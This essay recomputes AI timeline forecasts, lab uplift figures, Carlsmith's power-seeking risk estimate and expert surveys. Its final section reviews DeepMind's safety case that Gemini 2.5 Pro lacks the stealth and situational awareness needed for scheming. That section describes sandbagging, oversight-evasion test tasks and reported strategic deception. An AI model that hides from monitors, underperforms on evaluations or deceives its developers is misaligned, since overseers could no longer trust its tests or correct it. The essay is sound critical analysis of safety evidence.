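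In a model with a fixed compute requirement, cutting the training compute input to a quarter without changing algorithmic efficiency wrongly delays the forecast date by about seven months, at growth of 12x a year, even though no AI has become less capable. The two inputs have to change together, like the starting horizon and the doubling time in the *AI 2027* code.

The division also treats efficiency as a single number, but some designs, like transformers, gain more as computation grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months and asks them to publish the data. Outsiders can't make these measurements at the scale of the largest models.

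### Models that outsiders have never used

Kaplan's essay also charts the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before later training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) picked out three unreleased models on the charts, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best that Anthropic had released. A forecast based on public models therefore starts too low. If the company is three months ahead of its products, the forecast should put each of its milestones three months earlier, but outsiders rarely know the size of the lead.

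OpenAI had published a similar chart two weeks before, with 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to it for METR. The measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Outsiders can repeat the fit but can't recompute the points, because OpenAI tested the models on text from its private codebase. They also can't put the two companies' curves on one scale.

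### How much AI speeds up research

Forecasts of automated research depend on "uplift", the factor by which AI multiplies people's output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) used a standard economic formula to estimate what this does for research:

U = M^β

U is the uplift for a researcher, M is the growth in code output, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at 50%, the uplift is 2.8. Kwa varied how easily code can substitute for other research work and found that this hardly changed the result over a plausible range. The share of time matters much more, but Kwa fixed it at 50% for simplicity. With M still at 8, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9, and 70% gives 4.3.

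Producing eight times as much code may also mean doing less than eight times as much work. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a more detailed version of Kwa's model gives an uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. Anthropic could settle part of the disagreement with data on code quality and how its researchers spend their time.

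In April, Anthropic had said that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kwa's figure, because research needs computation as well as labour. Under a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55, a 2.8-fold uplift in labour makes progress only 1.8 times as fast. Kwa could not check Anthropic's estimate because the company hasn't published its method.

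More direct measurements also have problems. METR (2026) ran an experiment comparing developers' work with and without AI, but called the result unreliable and probably too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times, so a forecaster can get quite different inputs depending on which measure they use.

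Even the estimate from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic depends on evidence that readers can't see. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputed METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic expanded its research computing in step with the uplift, as it had good reason to do, AI's share falls below 50%. For a doubling of pace, that lowers AI's contribution from a factor of 1.7, the figure used in the AI Futures Project's November revision, to less than 1.4. Outsiders also lack the data to check whether Anthropic expanded its research computing that way.

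### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The October rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

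These rates describe work that researchers chose to give to agents, not a fixed test. The rates understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid tasks the agents do badly. Regrading the same tasks would help separate these effects, but the tasks are OpenAI's internal work. The November report has no separate section on methods or data, though an earlier *Research acceleration* (2026) report, from September, had a methods appendix. The September report also warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures like these.

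The published percentages still allow a rough reanalysis. Drawing METR's logistic curve through the two rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands, gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of five months. If the slope is kept the same in both months, the doubling time is about three and a half months.

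Two points per curve are very weak evidence, but the doubling time they give is close to METR's 3.6 months. The horizon is less than a tenth of the 27 hours that the best public models reached on METR's new tasks.

### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update used company figures in two new ways of forecasting the Automated Coder. A simple version of the uplift method needs only three inputs: the present coding uplift u, the time d in which u − 1 doubles, and the uplift U that an Automated Coder would provide. The method extrapolates u − 1 because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. The time remaining is

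t = d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The extra output (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Where the value comes from | Months remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
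| Present uplift of 1.2 | Top of the range from METR's experiment | 33 |
| Present uplift of 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | Staff surveys, adjusted by the forecasters | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32 | Median in the full AI Futures Model | 25 |

The forecast date depends most on the estimate of present uplift. For this, Kokotajlo weighed METR's experiment, the staff survey and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. A reader can look up the experiment and the survey average, but not the reasoning behind Greenblatt's estimate.

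The doubling time also starts from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Over that period the extra output, u − 1, doubled 3.6 times, or about once every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues. The doubling time from the surveys is still right if staff always exaggerate the extra output by the same factor, but it is too short if their exaggeration has grown. A reader who sees only the averages can't tell whether it has.

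The required uplift is not based on any measurement. A commenter on the AI Futures Project site questioned whether any speed-up of human programmers shows that AI could work without them. The reply was that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift is a reasonable proxy for how much remains. The proxy is reasonable as long as the last few tasks that need a human aren't much harder than the rest.

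The revenue method fits an exponential curve relating AI capabilities to the leading company's annual revenue, extends it, and estimates how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown about 10x a year, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used medians of 5x to 7x for current growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in 2026.

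If an Automated Coder required 100 times today's revenue, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would be two years away if revenue grew 10x a year, 2.6 years at 6x and three years at 4.7x. Readers can check past growth against reported revenue, but the revenue required is a guess. Commenters on the update also objected that companies can sell more without getting closer to AI that works alone, and that competition can hold revenue down while capabilities rise.

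### The laboratories' figures and the five questions

The AI Futures Project gives values for its inputs and sources for most of them, though one source is private. Anthropic gives a limit on training compute but doesn't name the models that fall under it, and OpenAI gives success rates for tasks that outsiders can't inspect.

Outsiders can easily rerun most of the formulas. The hardware multiplication, Kwa's estimate and the simple uplift forecast need only a calculator. The main exception is Anthropic's method for estimating its own research speed-up.

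Outsiders have much less access to the raw data than they do for METR's time horizons. They can refit the published loss curves, but they can't repeat OpenAI's tasks or measure the loss of an unreleased model.

Outsiders can replace Kokotajlo's judgements, since each is a single number in a short formula, but the judgements inside the companies' figures are harder to replace. For example, OpenAI's task lengths are estimates, and a critic who thinks they are too long can't re-estimate them without seeing the tasks.

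Inconsistencies between versions can undermine both public forecasts and company figures. One reader of the AI Futures Model's site found what looked like the same forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher dated June 2028 on one page and November 2028 on another. The pages may have summarised the simulations differently, but the reader had to ask why the dates differed. A series of company figures is useful only if the measure stays the same from one report to the next. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computation.

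## Recomputing risk estimates and surveys built on people's judgements

Nobody can measure how likely AI is to take power from humanity, so estimates of that risk use people's judgements of probability. The arithmetic is usually simple enough to do on paper, but twelve reviewers of one well-known estimate gave overall figures from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The same set of answers can also give totals that differ by a factor of several, depending on how one combines them.

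### Six steps to a 5% risk

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. He considered systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand what holding power would let them do. He split the question into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

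| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
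| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each value is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying them is correct even if the steps are closely related. The product leaves out catastrophes that skip a step, for example if somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls the product a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

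He asks readers not to trust the numbers too much. The product ranges from about 1% with low values for every step to about 40% with high values. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. His note gives no new values for the six steps, so a reader can't tell which changed. Raising either of the 40% values to 80% would be enough, giving 10.3%. The fifth step's value may have changed. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021) includes replies Carlsmith wrote before the revision, and in one he says he has been thinking about changing that value. He thought that worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might be more correlated than he had assumed.

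Anyone can update the first step. If such systems are certain to be possible by 2070, the total rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. But this keeps the other five values from 2021, when Carlsmith was partly imagining fifty years of progress on safety. Someone who expects the systems much sooner has a reason to raise the third value too.

### Which steps divide the reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and put their probabilities in a public spreadsheet. Nine reviewers gave a value for every step.

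| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. $1 trillion harm | 5. Power lost | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
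| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The product of Kokotajlo's six values is about 108 times the product of Garfinkel's. A factor of 5 comes from their estimates of how hard alignment is (making AI systems that don't seek power in unintended ways). A factor of 3.2 comes from whether a large failure would grow into a complete loss of human power, and a factor of 2.6 comes from when the systems become possible. The other three steps together contribute another factor of 2.6.

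The pattern holds across the group. Leaving out Thorstad, whose values are extreme, alignment and the loss of power each account for about a quarter of the disagreement among the other eight, timelines for a fifth and incentives for about 2%. These shares are calculated in logarithms so that the contributions of the steps add up. Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and his values for alignment and the loss of power again explain most of the gap, a factor of 32,000. New evidence about incentives would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

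People can also reach similar totals for opposite reasons. The anonymous engineer and the philosopher David Wallace both put the risk at about 2%. The engineer thinks the systems will almost certainly be possible but gives trillion-dollar harm only a 10% chance. Wallace gives that harm a 95% chance, but his total is low because he thinks there is only a 10% chance that the systems will be possible by 2070. If the systems do become possible, the engineer's figure rises to 2.5% and Wallace's to 17%.

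### Does splitting the question lower the answer?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Carlsmith's 5% is much too low and attributes part of the error to the method. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain gives each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying n such steps gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the question. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy. He argues that the later probabilities should often be close to 100%, because if the first few unlikely-sounding steps have happened, whatever caused them is probably still at work.

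He tried it on himself. In a three-step version, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. When he then filled in all six steps off the cuff, he got 69%, although the question was almost the same.

Carlsmith had worried about this too and included a three-step version. Its values are 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The agreement with his six-step estimate of 5.1% is weak evidence, because he chose the values to be consistent and was used to thinking in six steps.

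A fairer test is to multiply each person's estimates for the steps and compare the result with their direct answer to the whole question. In 2023, 21 superforecasters reviewed the report. Their median estimates for the steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median direct answer was 1%. Some of that gap arises because a product of medians needn't equal the median of the products. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but his overall figure was 65%. By contrast, Bates surveyed 42 readers of AI risk forums for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* and found that their overall estimates roughly matched the products of their steps. Multiplying steps seems to bias some people's estimates downward, but this can't explain most of the disagreement. Even a fivefold correction would raise Carlsmith's 5% only to about 25%.

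Carlsmith replies to Soares that some claims do need many things to be true, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe has at least three separate parts: the AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

Soares also objects that one could just as well multiply the probabilities of what humanity needs to survive, such as twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative values of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival has a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't need all three, because researchers might solve an easy problem in less than twenty years. He is right, but his own calculation likewise omits catastrophes that skip one of its steps. Both results are therefore minimums,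 and a minimum of 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival allows any risk from 5% to 77.5%.

Eli Lifland made a related point in his review. Carlsmith's steps lead a reader to ask whether some particular system will take over. Lifland would rather ask how humanity reaches a position where nobody deploys such a system, which is a harder condition to meet when many companies and countries can build one. Carlsmith thought this would bring in too many other subjects, such as people misusing AI that works as intended. Lifland agreed that it would make the project harder, but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe. Rerunning the six numbers could not settle his criticism, because it is about what the steps draw attention to.

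Philosophers have since argued over a similar model, in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that because of how the layers depend on one another, the risk that all of them fail is higher than the small chance someone with no opinion about any layer might first expect.

### How a survey average became 1.6%

Bates used the 42 survey responses to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, but they had no 2070 deadline and separated an AI out of human control from one that people deliberately use to cause a disaster. With a single typical value for each step, the responses implied an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, once somebody has built advanced AI.

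Bates then treated the spread of answers as uncertainty about the true values. A spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the picked answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The mean was 9.65%. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds, calculated by turning each probability into odds, averaging the logarithms and converting back.

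Bates's main conclusion is that an average risk estimate is misleading, because we probably live in a world where the risk is low, with a smaller chance that it is very high. Bates argues that a funder should spend more on finding out which is true. On this analysis, the most useful thing to learn would be whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

A made-up case with four steps shows how this works. Suppose each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and that the four are independent of one another. There are 16 equally likely combinations:

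| Steps at 0.9 | Combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 65.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |

The mean product is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, and the median is 0.81%. A single low value makes the product small, and high values can't make up for it because a probability can't exceed 1. Two thirds of the mean comes from the one combination without any low values.

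Now suppose that one underlying fact, such as whether alignment turns out to be easy, determines all four values. Half the time they are all 0.9, which gives a product of 65.6%, and the rest of the time they are all 0.1, which gives 0.01%.

| Summary of the products | Independent steps | Steps that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.25% | 33% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Chance that the risk is below 3% | 69% | 50% |
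| Chance that the risk is above 50% | 6% | 50% |

Each step has the same possible values in both cases, but the mean is five times higher when the values rise and fall together. An outsider who has only the published values can't tell which column applies. They also need to know how learning the value for one step would change the estimate for another.

Bates picked each answer separately, which assumes the answers are independent of each other. A commenter pointed out that someone optimistic about one step may well be optimistic about the rest, so Bates redid the calculation keeping each respondent's answers together. The mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the 18.7% from single typical values. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Missing answers may account for a little of the change, because the two calculations handle them differently. Bates thought an error of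 this size was tolerable when people's estimates span several orders of magnitude.

Keeping each respondent's answers together may overcorrect. Carlsmith doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how well governments respond, and thinks people's opinions about the two are more strongly linked than the two themselves. For example, someone who trusts the pessimists on one question has a reason to trust them on the others. The right answer could then lie between the two calculations.

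### Which average gives the probability?

Most of the gap between 17.3% and 1.6% comes from the choice of average, which commenters on the essay disputed at length. One of them proposed tossing a fair coin to choose between two other coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, even though the chances of heads and tails must add up to 100%.

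Bates had used the geometric mean of odds, which gives 50% here only because the example is symmetrical. In the four-step case where the values move together, catastrophe happens 33% of the time, so anyone who took bets on it at 1.4% would lose heavily.

The geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median in two large comparisons of ways to combine different people's forecasts. But one of its defenders recommends the ordinary mean of the probabilities for models whose assumptions exclude one another. That exception seems to apply here, because Bates describes the simulated results as different worlds we might be living in. If it does, the survey implies a risk of roughly 10% to 17%.

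Bates replied that the choice of average mattered less than the spread of results. But the spread also depends on whether the answers for different steps are correlated, as the last two rows of the table show. It also reflects the opinions of only 42 forum readers. If half of the recombined answers give a risk below 3%, that doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that the real risk is below 3%. Bates partly acknowledged this by listing the use of survey opinions among the essay's main weaknesses.

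### Putting the steps in a race

In a second essay, Bates kept the probabilities but changed the model's structure. The only date in Carlsmith's steps is the 2070 deadline, so the model's result doesn't depend on whether researchers solve alignment before or after a catastrophe. Bates turned the calculation into a race between an out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, and unrelated disasters such as a pandemic or a permanent world dictatorship. In each simulated run, whichever comes first decides the outcome.

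Bates fixed the probability of each step at its survey mean and drew only the dates at random from the answers, so that any difference in the result would come from the structure. The estimated risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

About 20% of survey respondents expected alignment to be solved before a catastrophe. A model that used only medians would miss this possibility. The median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057 and the median date for solving alignment was 2060, so the solution would always arrive slightly too late. Delaying the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the estimated risk, because researchers had longer to find a solution.

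Part of the fall is less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from other disasters happening first. The model also assumes that one discovery removes the danger completely. Drawing the dates separately repeats the earlier problem, because someone who expects an early catastrophe may also expect a late solution. The result is stronger evidence that the model's structure matters than that 6.7% is the right number. Bates presents it that way too, and suspects that a specialist could find a structural assumption with twice the effect.

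### Expert surveys: one question, two dates 69 years apart

A large survey doesn't rely on one person's numbers, but someone still has to combine thousands of answers into a single date. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when machines will be able to do all human work. The most quoted result from the 2023 survey is a 50% chance that this will happen by 2047.

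Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the individual answers. The earlier analysis used notebooks that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order, so he rewrote the code from scratch. AI Impacts announced the new code in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and both the code and the data are public.

Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The analyst draws a curve through each person's points, averages the curves, and reads off the year when the average reaches 50%.

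The original curves fit some respondents' answers poorly. They were gamma distributions, which have two parameters and so usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these with curves that match every answer exactly, and the combined result hardly changed. Most of the old fits were acceptable, and he found no other family of curves that made a large difference.

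The choice of average has a bigger effect, though mostly on the early and late dates. The original analysis took the mean of the probabilities for each year, and Adamczewski prefers the median. If six researchers in ten say 1% and the other four say 95%, the mean is about 39% and the median is 1%. Opinion on automating every occupation is split like this. For the years around 2080 to 2100, one cluster of answers is near zero and another is near certainty. In the original analysis, the sceptics kept the mean below 80% until 2843. The median doesn't depend on how extreme their answers are, so it gives a narrower range of dates. The two averages cross somewhere in the middle, and the 50% dates under his settings are very similar to the original ones. He says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement.

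Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer forces the average to the same extreme. These answers can be replaced with milder ones, as Bates did by changing 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, but in the expert survey the result depends heavily on the replacement values. The geometric mean came close to the ordinary mean only when Adamczewski raised all lower answers to roughly 10% and lowered all higher ones to roughly 90%.

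The wording of the questions has by far the largest effect. Some researchers estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The original analysis gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the dates should be about the same because occupations consist of tasks. The gap may have arisen partly because the occupations group first answered questions about particular jobs, and only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

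A second difference in wording affects both groups. Half of the respondents were given a probability of success and named the year by which it would be reached, while the other half were given a year and estimated the probability of success by then. For tasks, the median researcher who named a year expected a 50% chance of success within 20 years. The median researcher who gave probabilities put the chance at only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

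| Choice | Effect on the 50% date |
|---|---|
| Type of curve | hardly any |
| Mean or median | small, but large for the 20% and 80% dates |
| Naming a year or giving a probability (tasks) | about 20 years |
| Tasks or occupations | 69 years |

Adamczewski gives the two questions equal weight and gets a combined median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He argues that readers will remember only one number, and that separate results let them pick the one they like. Of the seven articles he found that cited a date from either question, six gave only the earlier date.

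His argument is reasonable, but 2073 is a compromise between two incompatible answers, and someone who gave the answer about tasks more weight would get an earlier date. People soon used the new number in arguments anyway. *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told*, a LessWrong post, relayed his results and offered a bet to people who expect AI much sooner than the median expert. Those results came from the same 2023 answers, so they added no new expert opinion. The 69-year gap is probably more useful than any date in the middle of it for deciding how far to trust such surveys.

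### How the judgement-based estimates answer the five questions

All of these estimates list their inputs. Carlsmith explains each of his six values, and the spreadsheet of reviewers links to most of the full reviews. Each number is still someone's opinion, so a critic can replace a value but can't show that the author got it wrong.

The formulas are public and mostly simple. Anyone can repeat Carlsmith's multiplication, and Bates published the spreadsheets behind both essays. Adamczewski's code is open, but his exact-fitting curves come from a proprietary method he offers as a paid service. He stored the fitted curves with the code, so outsiders can average them in new ways for free, but they can't fit the same kind of curve to a new answer.

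The raw data are people's answers, and they are most useful with one row per person. An outsider can then see whether people who are pessimistic about one step are also pessimistic about the others, which a table of medians doesn't show. However, nobody can go back and ask the 2023 researchers both versions of a question.

These estimates consist entirely of people's judgements. The papers record those judgements well, except for how a change in one would affect the others. Carlsmith gives the chance of each step if the earlier ones happen, but he doesn't say how his fifth value would change if alignment proved harder than he expects. A critic who updates one value therefore has to guess how to adjust the rest.

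The weakest point is keeping versions consistent. Carlsmith revised his estimate to more than 10% and dated the change, but he left the old values for the steps, so they no longer multiply to his published estimate. Adamczewski's report gives the original date for occupations as 2116 in the text and 2110 in a summary table, a small mismatch that readers can check only by running the code.

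## Reviewing a safety case from its public text

Outsiders can rerun Carlsmith's estimate by changing a number, but to check a safety case they have to examine the argument and the tests behind it. In an unusually explicit safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outsiders reviewed the text and concluded that the test results only weakly support that claim. Most of the tests are public, and one half of the evidence has weakened as DeepMind has repeated the tests on newer models.

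### The argument and its tests

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind set out the case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", so DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model's aims are good. The claim follows from two others:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness.
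- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to work out and use details of the setting it runs in. DeepMind based the first claim on three threats: an AI could sabotage code, sabotage research or steer people into bad decisions. It based the second claim on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

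The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) rates the model's situational awareness as poor and its stealth as moderate, with low success rates on three of the five stealth tests. In one stealth test, the model answers customer support tickets and scores best by breaking the rules without being caught by occasional checks. In one situational awareness test, the model has to notice that a setting limits the length of its output and change it to finish the task.

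Lacking either ability is enough for the safety case, so the two sets of tests together can give more confidence than either alone. A reader who is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth, and independently 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness, can be 99% sure that it lacks at least one. But a model with both abilities might deliberately do badly on both sets of tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A reader who thinks there is a 5% chance of sandbagging can be at most 95% sure that the model lacks at least one ability, however good the results look.

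### Four person-months with the published text

Barrett and colleagues published their review in April 2026. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers saw no confidential evidence, unlike METR when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. The work went roughly as follows:

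1. Each member read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid groupthink.
2. The team worked out what the case covered and which decision it supported, and checked the logic of each step.
3. They drew their own model of the system, because the paper did not include one.
4. They listed ways the system could cause severe harm, including some that need neither stealth nor situational awareness.
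5. They looked for counter-examples to DeepMind's theory and judged how strongly the tests supported each claim.
6. They wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not established its conclusion.

Many of the main doubts came up in the first reading. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of the four person-months reconstructing that information.

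The paper does not define "severe harm". Elsewhere DeepMind describes it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also could not tell what deployment the case covered. "Internal deployment" might mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The paper doesn't specify who checks the AI's work, how fast they can intervene or which tools the AI can use. The reviewers' own model of the system has eleven components, including memory, access controls and human reviewers, and they say that DeepMind tested only the language model. That criticism is a little harsh, because the tests do give the model tools and a program for using them. But that setup may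 differ from the one Google's employees use, which the paper doesn't describe.

The least supported premise in DeepMind's safety case is its claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind uses this claim to argue that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause such harm. Its diagram labels the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. They call this an intuitive analogy. It also assumes that companies will monitor AI as closely as they monitor staff, and that the same kind of monitoring will work on AI.

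### Do CrowdStrike and Knight Capital defeat the premise?

The reviewers offer two main counter-examples, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

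The CrowdStrike incident refutes the premise as written if a loss of $1 billion counts as severe, which is the reviewers' threshold. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount, so its incident doesn't refute the premise. DeepMind's description of severity is vaguer, and one could argue that neither incident was severe enough to meet it.

Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about sabotage. The argument therefore requires only a narrower premise, that oversight stops people who intend harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it. The accidents are indirect evidence against this premise, because they show that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, and a saboteur could submit the same change and call it a mistake. But the saboteur would have to know which change to make. Engineers also make a huge number of changes for every one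 that ends in disaster, so the accidents are weak evidence of how often sabotage would succeed.

The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on positions that one of its traders had deliberately hidden. The bank had ordinary oversight, and the loss was far above $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that this trader was exceptionally good at hiding, but if every successful deceiver counts as exceptional, no example could refute the premise.

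The premise may still be right as a rough tendency, since most employees who wanted to wreck their company would probably fail. But a rough tendency is too weak to support a claim that a model "could not" cause severe harm. DeepMind could repair this part of its case by naming the deployment and showing how often its reviewers catch deliberate sabotage there.

### What the case was for

The reviewers list 20 specific doubts about the argument and mark ten as already published by DeepMind. For example, an AI might act too fast for human overseers, companies might save money by watching it less closely, and the tests might be too hard or too specific to reveal much about real sabotage. The paper's abstract calls the models "almost certainly incapable" of scheming that causes severe harm, which is softer than the top claim. DeepMind also limited the case to the tested models and immediate successors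 within four months.

Barrett and colleagues doubted whether the case was meant to support a deployment decision. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If it was meant as research, some of the omissions, such as the lack of a full hazard log, are not serious flaws. The undefined terms and the unsupported premise are problems for either purpose. The reviewers add that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

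DeepMind has since applied the inability argument to a released model, Gemini 3 Pro. External testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) answers that severe harm is very unlikely because the model is not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind did not, however, attach formal acceptance criteria to the tests.

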